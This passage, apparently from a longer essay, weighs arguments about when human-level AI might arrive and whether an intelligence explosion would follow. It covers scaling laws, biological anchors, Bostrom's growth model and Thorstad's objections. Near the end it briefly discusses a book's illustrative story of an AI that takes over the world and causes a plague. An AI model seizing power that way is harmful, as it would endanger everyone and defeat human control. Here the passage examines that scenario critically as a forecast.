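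Running a brain also takes more than a map of its connections. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly whose movements came from a model of 139,255 real neurons. The fly walks and grooms itself, but Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that it can't form memories, because the model has no rules for how experience changes the connections. A human emulation with the same defect would be useless as an AI researcher, since it would forget each experiment as soon as it ended.

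A deeper problem, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, is that scientists can't yet work out what a neuron does from its shape and connections. Nobody has recorded every signal from at least nine-tenths of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. It is also unclear whether a faithful copy must include hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells or particular proteins. Copying a brain therefore requires a good deal of brain science, which supports Allen and Greaves, although the science needed is knowledge of the brain's parts and not a theory of intelligence.

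An easier project is to train a program to predict what a brain will do. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes a plan to train a model on data that scientists will collect over five years, though some doubt that the project is feasible or would be useful. Zanichelli and colleagues would call such a program a simulation unless it also reproduced the brain's inner workings. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate her style very well, but if asked about a childhood holiday that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make up an answer.

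According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, scientists believe human emulation is a matter of "when, not if", but probably a few decades away. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all. Chalmers allowed up to a century for simulating cells and their connections, another for whatever else matters inside the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings. Emulation is probably Ana's best argument that human-level AI is possible, but fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it, so it gives little support to a twenty-year forecast.

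### Training and scaling laws

Chalmers also mentioned machine learning in 2010 as one of several possible routes, but there was little reason then to think that more training would keep producing more ability. The best evidence for that idea came ten years later.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models of different sizes and measured how well each predicted text. Their measure, called the loss, is high when a model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. They found that the loss fell in a regular way as they increased the size of the model, the amount of text or the computing power. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. For computing power C, used as efficiently as possible, the law was roughly

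L(C) = (k/C)^0.05

where k is a constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a reduction of 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes about a million times the power. These are poor returns, but they are predictable. Some of the trends held while the quantity on the horizontal axis grew more than ten-million-fold.

One argument unavailable to Moravec and Chalmers is that a company doesn't need a new theory of language or thought to build a better model. It can train small models, plot how their performance improves with computing power, and estimate what a bigger one will achieve before paying to train it. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss this way, using models trained with less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

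Scaling laws are still only observed patterns. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that Kaplan's group had given the wrong advice about how to divide computing power between a larger model and more text. Their model, Chinchilla, did better than an earlier DeepMind model using about the same computing power, with a quarter of the size and over four times as much training text. Their formula also included a fixed amount of loss that no training can remove, because nobody can perfectly predict what a person will write next.

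Ben's best reply is that he asked for a machine that can do AI research, and steady improvement in predicting text doesn't guarantee that. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model can lower it by getting better at predicting football reports. Particular abilities can also appear abruptly. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020, a version with 13 billion weights got fewer than one in ten three-digit additions right, while the full version, with 175 billion, got about four in five. Nobody could have predicted that jump from the smooth loss curve alone.

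Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of correct answers goes from 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent to 60 per cent. A researcher who marks only whole answers therefore sees a sudden leap where marking each digit would show steady improvement.

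This makes the jumps less mysterious, but it helps Ana predict one only if she knows which smaller skills make up the ability and can measure them. Addition is easy to divide into digits, but nobody has a list of the skills that make up AI research. Some of those skills, such as noticing that everyone in the field is asking the wrong question, may rarely appear in the training data. The research group Epoch AI also estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human writing between 2026 and 2032. They can partly replace it with problems whose answers a computer can check, which works better for programming than for judging whether an idea is worth two years of work.

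Scaling laws therefore don't predict which abilities will come next. Language models differ from Dreyfus's monkey, whose progress was just as steady, in the range of unplanned abilities they have gained along the way.

### Biological anchors

If computing power can make up for missing knowledge, one can ask how much would be enough and when somebody will be able to afford it. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to answer this in a 2020 draft report forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

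Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. She then estimated how quickly better methods would reduce that amount, how quickly computing would get cheaper, and how much a company or government would be willing to spend as budgets grew. She used these estimates to work out when the training cost would fall within someone's budget.

To estimate the computation needed, she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The smallest compares training to a childhood. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, it does 10²⁴ in thirty years, or about a billion seconds. The largest is evolution. She estimated that all the nervous systems in our ancestors' history did about 10⁴¹ operations. (Shulman and Bostrom's 10²⁵ neurons, at one operation per second each for a billion years, come to 3 × 10⁴¹.) Between these,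 she estimated the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain, based on what researchers knew about how much more data larger networks need. She gave these middle estimates 65 per cent of the weight, evolution 10 per cent and the childhood 5 per cent. Another 10 per cent went to an estimate based on the size of the human genome, and the last 10 per cent to the possibility that all the estimates were too low. The median date was around 2050.

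If evolution wasn't very lucky, the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ operations should be an upper limit on the computation needed, since engineers could simply repeat evolution if they never thought of anything better. The selection effect matters here because it could hide such luck. If evolution succeeded on only one planet in a billion, a single repetition would almost certainly fail, and engineers might have to run a billion of them.

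In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky called the whole method a trick that never works. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that you can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. By the same reasoning, he wrote, one could forecast AI by asking when computers could get 20 watts of electricity, since a brain runs on about that much. He also noted that Moravec had predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would match the brain by 2010. Computers did reach the speed Moravec had named, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky thought the amount of computation needed depends on what researchers know, and that one discovery could reduce it enormously. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

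Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the anchors mainly to put rough limits on the date. This is reasonable, but Yudkowsky's objection applies to the limits too. A limit on how much computing a known method needs is useful only if the method works, and nobody had shown that training a network as powerful as a brain would produce transformative AI.

Cotra was right to give the childhood anchor little weight. By Epoch AI's estimate, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the childhood figure, and GPT-4 did not transform the world. But she underestimated how quickly methods would improve. She expected better methods to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, whereas Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI found in 2024 that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over ten years, halving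 every two and a half years reduces the requirement 16-fold, while halving every eight months reduces it about 33,000-fold. This error, of the kind Yudkowsky had warned about, made her forecast too late.

Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, partly because she had started forecasting a less capable AI, something close to the first machine. She had come to think that an AI good enough to automate AI research would soon lead to AI that could do everything else, and that developers could train the first kind with less computation than she had assumed for the second. But her biological anchors were estimates for a whole human mind, and there is no separate biological estimate for the part that does AI research.

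## How the method that produces the first machine affects later growth

The method people use to build the first machine affects how easy the machine is to improve, how long each improvement takes, and how many of the easy improvements people will have made before it exists. Ana may still want to leave the first machine to the engineers. She can say that however they make it, it will be better than they are at designing AI, so it will do the rest. Good reasoned this way, since his paragraph applies to any ultraintelligent machine, whatever its history.

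### Methods that people can extend

Chalmers's argument contains very little engineering, but it does rely on one fact about the method. He needs it for the extension premise, the step from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any person. Chalmers calls a method of making AI extendible if people can easily improve it so that it produces more intelligent systems. He then argues:

1. If people make human-level AI, they will make it by an extendible method.
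2. If they make it by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will produce AI more intelligent than any human.

Chalmers thinks claims 2 and 3 follow from the definition, which leaves only claim 1 to defend, but claim 3 doesn't quite follow. His human-level AI only has to match an average person, so a method could be easy to improve and still reach its limit before it produced anything better than the best person. It might produce only a slightly better version of Chiang's average programmer.

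The usual way of making human-level intelligence is to have children, and that method isn't obviously extendible to greater intelligence. Chalmers observes that better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies, though genetic engineering might one day. Brain emulation has a similar problem. Once a copy behaves like the original, adding detail only makes it more faithful. Simulating every molecule instead of just the firing neurons would take vastly more computing power without making the person more intelligent.

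Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising. Programmers have found ways to improve almost every program they have written. People who got human-level AI from machine learning could improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, and people who got it from artificial evolution could change the selection rules or run more generations. Chalmers expected human-level AI to come from an extendible method, or from a method such as emulation that would soon help people find an extendible one. For example, emulated scientists could work at high speed, and experiments on them might reveal how brains think.

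The scaling laws support Chalmers's view that machine learning is extendible, because they describe a method that developers know how to extend by spending more. They also show that extending such a method can be very expensive.

McDermott objected that nobody can extend a method forever. Chalmers replied that he needs only a small extension, enough to get past human level, and that more intelligent systems would then invent their own methods. So Ana can use his argument without knowing which learning algorithm will work. But she needs some idea of what kind of method will produce human-level AI to judge whether anyone will be able to extend it.

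### What the proportionality thesis requires

Chalmers's argument for growth beyond the first machine depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He later called this the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on it.

Steady gains of 10 per cent per generation compound to a hundredfold improvement by the 49th machine. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, the total improvement levels off near 21 per cent. After five generations, steady gains have produced a 61 per cent improvement, while halving gains have produced 20.6 per cent and are already close to their limit.

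Intelligence can also grow without limit when each generation gains less than the last. If the nth generation gains 10/n per cent, the first four gains are 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 per cent, and intelligence eventually passes every level. But a hundredfold improvement would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations, so the absence of a ceiling is not enough for Ana.

Chalmers allows Ana to restrict the proportionality thesis to one class of systems and to a hundred generations or so, as long as people can make a first machine that belongs to that class. If the thesis holds for trained neural networks but fails for emulated brains, an emulation could be the first machine and still not start an intelligence explosion.

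A teacher in the audience at Berkeley suggested to Chalmers that Good's reasoning might apply to teaching, and Chalmers turned the idea into a parody. If people could train a superteacher, better than every existing teacher, she could train even better ones, and there would "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'". This won't happen, probably in part because pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. An emulated brain would have the same limits until somebody learned how to redesign it.

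Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design. He notes that Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) answers that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were available, and that it can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. And Turing's machines couldn't design anything, so they are no evidence that good designers make better designers. Thorstad is right about all of this. The example makes proportionality easier to imagine but gives little reason to expect it to last for 49 generations.

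### Bostrom's growth model

Bostrom put the problem in a form that allows the difficulty of improvement to change:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that people and machines put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. The formula is true by definition, so its predictions depend on what one assumes about the two quantities.

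*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to this part of Bostrom's book, summarises his view of recalcitrance on each route. Better diet and public health soon bring steeply diminishing returns. Genetic enhancement might become easier as methods improve and then harder again, and each new generation takes years to grow up. Emulation is hard until the first human emulation works. It should then get easier for a while, because engineers can edit software instead of scanning tissue. AI software might improve abruptly if researchers found one crucial insight after everything else was in place. Bostrom also thought that a new human-level AI could gain a lot if it read the whole internet or its owners bought it more hardware.

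A commenter on the guide asked why a human-level AI wouldn't have read most of the internet already, while it was still stupid. Language models do learn from a large part of the internet in pre-training, and companies already run them on enormous numbers of chips. If the first machine is a language model, its makers will have gained much of the benefit of more reading and more hardware before it exists. A small team that discovered a new kind of AI would still have both benefits to gain.

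Bostrom illustrated the formula with numbers. Before a point he calls the crossover, people do most of the work of improving the system, and its capacity doubles every 18 months. At the crossover the system contributes as much as people do, and its contribution then grows with its capacity. He also assumes that a system twice as capable is half as hard to improve. If I is the system's capacity, with I = 1 at the crossover, then

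dI/dt = k(1 + I)I

where k is (ln 2)/18 per month. The 1 in the brackets is the effort people contribute, the I beside it is the system's own effort, and the I outside the brackets comes from the falling recalcitrance. Capacity first doubles after 7.5 months. It reaches a thousand times its starting level just before 18 months, and at 18 months it becomes infinite.

The predicted growth depends mostly on the assumption about recalcitrance. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, pointed out that constant recalcitrance gives only exponential growth, and that if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, growth eventually becomes linear. The table applies these alternatives to Bostrom's figures, with everything else at the crossover unchanged.

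| A system twice as capable is | First doubling | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| half as hard to improve | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| equally hard to improve | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| twice as hard to improve | 15.4 months | 2,100 years |

The time to the first doubling varies between cases by at most a factor of about two, so it would be hard to predict later growth from that doubling alone. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, likewise warns that gains over a few generations needn't lead to sustained acceleration.

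Bostrom used Moore's law to argue that recalcitrance falls. If the effort that goes into computing stays roughly constant while capacity doubles every 18 months, each unit of capacity must take less and less effort. Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant, since the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. But this correction matters less than he thinks, because transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those years. The last doubling added roughly a million times as many transistors as the first, for 18 times the effort. By Bostrom's definition, which counts effort per unit, the recalcitrance of chips fell enormously. Thorstad's better point is that a chip with a million times as many transistors isn't a million times as intelligent, so Moore's law isn't evidence about the recalcitrance of intelligence.

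The crossover may also be a long way off. The reading-group guide gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 per cent faster. If Google's staff spend half a per cent of their time searching, the company saves 0.05 per cent of its working hours, which will hardly speed up the next improvement. Improving a system doesn't help its makers much until the system does a large share of their work.

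### How long each round takes

Bostrom's equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers have to train and test a model before it can help with its successor. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. He shows that capability can't become infinite in finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If each generation takes three months, only six fit into Bostrom's 18 months. Even if each greatly improves on the last, six finite improvements can't make capability infinite. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, which most recent growth models leave out.

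Fermi's reactor shows how much the delay matters. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives its multiplication factor as 1.0006, which means that each generation of neutrons was 0.06 per cent larger than the last. The number of neutrons took two minutes to double because about 0.6 per cent of them emerged late, from the breakdown of other atoms, and the reaction couldn't grow without them. If all the neutrons had emerged at once, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same multiplication factor.

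The time between generations of AI depends on the method used to build them. A program that improves by editing its own code can try a new version within minutes. Pre-training a large language model takes weeks or months, and to shorten that time, a company would have to use smaller models, find faster training methods or make improvements that need no retraining. Ana's forecast of how fast the first machine's successors will improve therefore depends partly on what kind of machine she expects the first one to be.

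### One new idea or thousands of tools

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a very short takeoff because he thinks superintelligence will come from a method nobody has discovered yet. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent and that the new method will work more like the brain. His evidence that such a method exists is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of roughly a hundred million similar units, and the plan for the whole brain fits into the genome, yet people with this one design have invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that researchers haven't found.

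Byrnes thinks that most of the work on brain-like AI will come before the method does anything impressive. Going from that point to superintelligence might take between zero and thirty person-years of research, and a team of fifteen could do thirty in two years. AI 2027, a scenario based on language models, has millions of person-years of research between similar points. Byrnes explains the difference by saying that language models learn mainly by imitating people, which gives them human abilities quickly but makes it unclear how they can go much further. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, as the program AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Once such a program reaches the level of a skilled human, which is hard, it takes little extra work to get it far beyond any human.

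Byrnes also expects the new method to need very little computing power, perhaps a single gaming chip even for training. Once it worked, its makers could easily give it more artificial neurons, run it faster and copy it. Christiano might say that they would have used these advantages earlier, to make up for weaknesses in a cruder version. Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if something still held the cruder version back for years, and he can't see what that would be. This is a fair challenge, but he can't identify an obstacle partly because nobody knows how the method works.

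In Bostrom's terms, Byrnes predicts low recalcitrance. Forecasters who base their forecasts on language models often expect recalcitrance to be high and rising, but think that AIs doing research will increase optimization power even faster. Byrnes's takeoff doesn't need AI to do any of the research. He thinks that by the time his brain-like AI is good at designing AI, it will be good at everything else too, and the controversial part of the takeoff will be over.

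This lets Ana avoid the regress completely, since people would take AI almost all the way to superintelligence themselves. But it makes Ben's question harder to answer. Byrnes says that nobody knows how the cortex works, despite decades of research and billions of dollars, and he adds "who really knows" to his estimate of five to 25 years. He also concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare, though he cites a few simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, that people could have had many years earlier.

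Hanson thinks intelligence has no core to discover. He takes the word to mean being good at many different mental tasks, and thinks brains are good at these tasks because evolution filled brains with thousands of useful parts. Programmers are slowly building a similar collection of software tools. Most new tools are old ones adapted to slightly different circumstances, and in nine years as an AI researcher Hanson never saw a choice of overall design make a huge difference. He compares someone who expects a single project to build superintelligence to a person in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging it.

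On this view, recalcitrance is high because there is no single place to improve intelligence. Better software may help people write better software, but it helps everybody who can buy it, so there is no special reason to expect one project to pull ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expects the takeoff to be spread across the whole economy. It could still be fast by ordinary standards, because he has predicted that the economy could eventually double in between a month and a year. He makes an exception for brain emulation, where the last improvement could bring a sudden gain because an emulation that almost works is nearly useless.

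Language models fit neither picture well. They gained many abilities from one training method, which doesn't fit the expectation that programmers will build each tool separately. But they have needed vast computing power and thousands of researchers, and several companies have kept pace with one another, which is closer to what Hanson would expect. Byrnes can reply that language models are the wrong kind of AI, in which case their history is poor evidence about the right kind.

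### Thorstad's objections to rapid growth

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. Ana could answer all of Ben's questions about the first machine and still not have answered Thorstad.

Thorstad considers it an extraordinary claim that intelligence will grow exponentially or faster until machines are as far above people as people are above mice, and he asks for extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth often stops. A famous 1960 model projected that world population would reach infinity by 2026, but growth slowed, and United Nations projections have the population levelling off at around 11 billion. Thorstad says Bostrom's suggestion that one clever insight might produce superintelligence is possible, but without evidence it only restates the hope. Byrnes offers the cortex as evidence, though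 it is better evidence that the insight exists than that so little work would remain once somebody had it.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. An AI that took over the research would still be left with the harder ideas.

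*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) accepts that ideas get harder to find and asks whether AI could add researchers fast enough to compensate. Its model for the quality of AI software, A, is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

where E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that doubling A lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Then E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, even though every discovery is harder than the last.

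In the paper's example, λ exceeds β by 0.39 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes about 24 per cent less time than the one before. Nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start. If β exceeded λ by 0.1 instead, each doubling would take 7 per cent longer than the one before, and nine would take four and a half years.

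This is a good answer to Thorstad's claim about ideas, but it describes an explosion in the number of artificial researchers rather than in their intelligence, because A in the example is the efficiency with which a company can run AI of a given ability. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and notes that nobody has properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He thinks the model may still set a lower limit, since the researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Chiang would ask whether a million average programmers could do that if one had failed.

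Thorstad also objects that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole will never run more than ten times faster. Yudkowsky had suggested, as a general reply, that intelligent agents look for ways round obstacles. A company that runs short of one resource will try to use more of another, whereas a reactor doesn't push out the control rod that is slowing it down.

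How well that works in AI research is an open question. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI could supply any number of researchers without supplying more chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a number called the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. If it is above one, enough extra researchers can make up for scarce experiments, and better software alone might lead to an intelligence explosion. If it is below one, useful research effort has a limit, however many AIs are added. An explosion would then require software to become so much easier to improve as it got better that a fixed number of human researchers could cause one without AI.

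Human researchers may limit later growth. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI has to become cheaper to run and take over the research tasks that only humans can do. The slower of these two processes determines how fast research capacity grows, and an intelligence explosion happens only if that growth outpaces the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. A company could therefore have a huge number of cheap AI researchers and still have to wait for a few human researchers.

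The method that produces the first machine affects both bottlenecks. Developers of language models need very large computers for their most important experiments, which makes a shortage of computing power hard to avoid. If Byrnes is right about the gaming chip, the researchers in his scenario could run thousands of experiments at once in an ordinary data centre.

Thorstad also points to physical limits. Transistors are already about ten atoms across, and the factories that make them cost billions of dollars. Nobody in this debate denies that growth must stop somewhere. Ord expects any real explosion to stop before it reaches the infinity in the equations, but it could still pass through many levels of ability first. Chalmers sees little reason to think human brains are close to the limit, and it would be a coincidence if evolution had recently stopped just short of it.

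Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. Over several decades, exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in chess and Go ratings and in weather forecasts. But whether gains look steady depends on the scale. In chess's Elo system, each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. Chalmers had warned that his argument would fail on some scales, such as a logarithmic one. Thorstad can fairly reply that those who predict a thousandfold increase in intelligence should say what they are measuring. For Ana's purposes, a better measure than chess would be how much each AI shortens the time it takes to make the next.

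Thorstad's objections are weaker against predictions of a smaller increase in intelligence. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge, and Ana may not need a thousandfold increase in intelligence. Chalmers imagines AIs that are not much more intelligent than people but run so fast that they achieve in a second what the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Such a machine would count as superintelligent for most purposes, though its makers would still need enormous computing power to run it.

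Ana's forecast requires both the first machine and enough growth after it. If she thinks the first machine has a 60 per cent chance of arriving in time, and that enough growth has a 30 per cent chance of following if it does, her probability of superintelligence is 18 per cent. A complete blueprint for the first machine would answer Ben's objection, but it would raise her estimate only to 30 per cent unless she could also learn from it something about how the machine could improve.

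## How much of the route a forecast must specify

Ben wants Ana to say how people will build the first machine. She can't, but forecasters often manage without that sort of detail. An insurer can predict roughly how many houses in a city will burn down next year without knowing which ones. How much Ana has to know depends on which of three claims she is making:

- The conditional claim is that if the first machine exists, superintelligence will follow.
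- The some-day claim is that the first machine will eventually exist.
- The dated claim is that it will exist by a particular year.

Good's paragraph supports only the conditional claim. We can judge that claim without knowing how people will build the first machine, but we need to know roughly what kind of machine it will be, because some kinds are easier to improve than others.

The some-day claim needs evidence that at least one route exists and that people will keep looking until they find it. Ana doesn't have to know which route it is. Mathematicians often prove that something exists without finding it. In the board game Hex, for example, two players take turns placing pieces, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A draw is impossible, so one player must have a winning strategy. John Nash argued that it can't be the second player. If it were, the first player could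 place a piece anywhere and then use the second player's strategy herself, because an extra piece never does any harm. So the first player can always win, but the proof doesn't show how, and someone who has read it can still lose every game. Human brains likewise show that a physical thing can be intelligent, but not how to build one.

For the dated claim, Ana needs some idea of how much work remains and how fast it is going. If she has none, she can use a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It applies when people have tried something for n years without success and Ana started with no opinion about the yearly chance of success. The chance that they will also fail for the next m years is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Researchers have worked on AI for seventy years since the Dartmouth workshop, so the chance of twenty more years without the first machine is 71/91, or 78 per cent,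 and the chance that someone builds it in that time is 22 per cent.

The rule is crude because it treats every year alike, although the field is now far larger. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, used more careful versions and estimated a chance of about 8 per cent for AGI by 2036. Still, the rule shows that Ana can give the dated claim a modest probability while knowing nothing about the route, though she would have to know more to say 80 per cent.

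### How an "if" becomes a forecast

People often start with the conditional claim and end up believing the dated one. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described how this happens in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement in *If and Then* (2007). A writer begins with "if" and a technology that might be possible, then moves to a consequence that seems to demand attention now, and by the end of the sentence the technology seems inevitable.

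Nordmann's clearest example concerns immortality. It is reasonable to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that the research will succeed is already complicit in murder, even though nobody has supplied any evidence that it will.

Nordmann contrasted this with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, and didn't have to assume any scientific breakthrough. The important questions, whether the trend had reason to continue and what could stop it, were about the present and the past.

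Nordmann also distrusted extending trends into new territory. In 2002 paralysed patients could use a brain implant to send a computer two bits of information a minute, and four years later they could send forty. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, if progress continued at a similar rate, they might communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that spelling out words by effort of concentration was not the beginning of a trend that led to speech-like communication of thoughts. The date was indeed too early. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported an implant that let a woman with motor neurone disease produce 62 words a minute, about two-fifths of the speed of conversation. It worked by decoding her attempts to move her mouth, so Nordmann was right that progress needed a different approach. But engineers found one, and they got much closer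 to the goal than his scepticism implied.

One of Nordmann's targets was Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Bostrom concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann compared this argument to that of creationists who want equal treatment because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution. He added that forecasters confuse what the laws of nature allow with what people can build.

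The comparison is unfair, because Bostrom asked people only to consider the possibility, and twenty years later that looks like good advice. A small chance of disaster can also be worth preparing for, which is why people insure their houses. Nordmann is right to criticise anyone who concludes that superintelligence is coming because we can't rule it out, but a sceptic who concludes that it won't happen because nobody knows how to build it makes the same kind of mistake.

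### Many routes and a predictable destination

On Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence*, Ana doesn't need to pick a route because there are several. People might write or train an AI, emulate a brain, breed or engineer cleverer people, connect brains to computers, or organise people and machines into more intelligent networks. If one route is blocked, people can try another, so Bostrom thought having several should increase our confidence that people will eventually reach superintelligence. Some routes also help with others. Cleverer people, for example, would presumably be better at AI research.

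This is a good argument for the some-day claim, but only the first two routes would produce a first machine directly. The other three would give Ben better engineers, and he could still ask what those engineers would build.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an outcome can be predictable even when the route to it is not. Yudkowsky has long used chess to illustrate this. A spectator at a game between a grandmaster and an amateur can be almost certain who will win, but she can't predict the grandmaster's moves, since if she could, she would play as well as he does.

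The spectator's confidence comes from the grandmaster's record, so Ana needs something equivalent. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as writing that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", and lists their reasons. AI companies plan to build it and expect to profit, and they could build AI systems that automate AI research. No law of physics prevents machines from being as intelligent as brains, just as none ruled out aeroplanes or nuclear weapons when those seemed out of reach.

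The reason about automating research is the same appeal to AI that Ben objected to. The other two are better. Many able people want to build superintelligence, no known law of physics rules it out, and they have no deadline. But a list of aeroplanes and nuclear weapons leaves out technologies that physics allows but engineers haven't yet achieved, such as a commercial fusion power station, which they have pursued since the 1950s. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive, and these reasons don't establish a date.

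The geneticist Preston Estep summed up the critics' answer with the phrase "then a miracle occurs". It comes from a Sidney Harris cartoon in which a mathematician has written those words in the middle of a blackboard full of equations, and a colleague suggests that he be more explicit in step two. The phrase is a good criticism of anyone who presents a chain of steps with one missing, but less so of Bostrom or Yudkowsky, who say openly that they don't know the steps and argue from other evidence. They should still give an estimate that reflects how much they don't know.

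Reviewers found the missing step a more serious problem for the rest of the book. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that the book spends whole chapters on what superintelligent machines would want but very little on how people would create them. Fast takeoff gets two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. Collier disagrees, because the book argues that humanity gets only one try, and if AI improves gradually, people can study each system and learn from their mistakes before the next one arrives.

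Collier's objection shows a limit of the chess comparison. A forecast that somebody will build superintelligence may not need to specify a route, because many different routes would make it true. But the forecast that everyone will die concerns what happens afterwards, which could depend on whether the machine appeared overnight or after ten years of slightly worse ones. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The usefulness of that rule would depend on how much computing power the route requires.

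The book includes a story about one AI that takes over the world, but Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares offer it only as an example, since nobody can know the details. Kraus finds the story's world strangely passive, because a plague lasts for years and nobody suspects the AI that caused it. Like Ben, he asks what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists, but he is mostly asking how society would respond. Job losses or attacks involving AI might alarm the public and lead governments to intervene, and researchers might use earlier AIs to make later ones safer. In Chalmers's terms, Kraus is asking about defeaters, which matter most for the dated claim because a ten-year ban would make a forecast for 2030 wrong but not a forecast for "some day".

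### Multiplying steps and adding routes

Suppose building the first machine requires four independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success. The chance of completing all four is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. Now suppose instead that there are three independent routes, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, and that any one is enough. The chance that all three fail is 0.7³, or 34 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 66 per cent. A forecaster can therefore make the first machine look unlikely by listing steps or likely by listing routes.

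Both calculations depend heavily on the assumption of independence. The chance of completing all four steps is 80 per cent if a single cause makes them all succeed or all fail, but 20 per cent if no two would fail in the same circumstances. The chance that at least one of the three routes succeeds can be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent.

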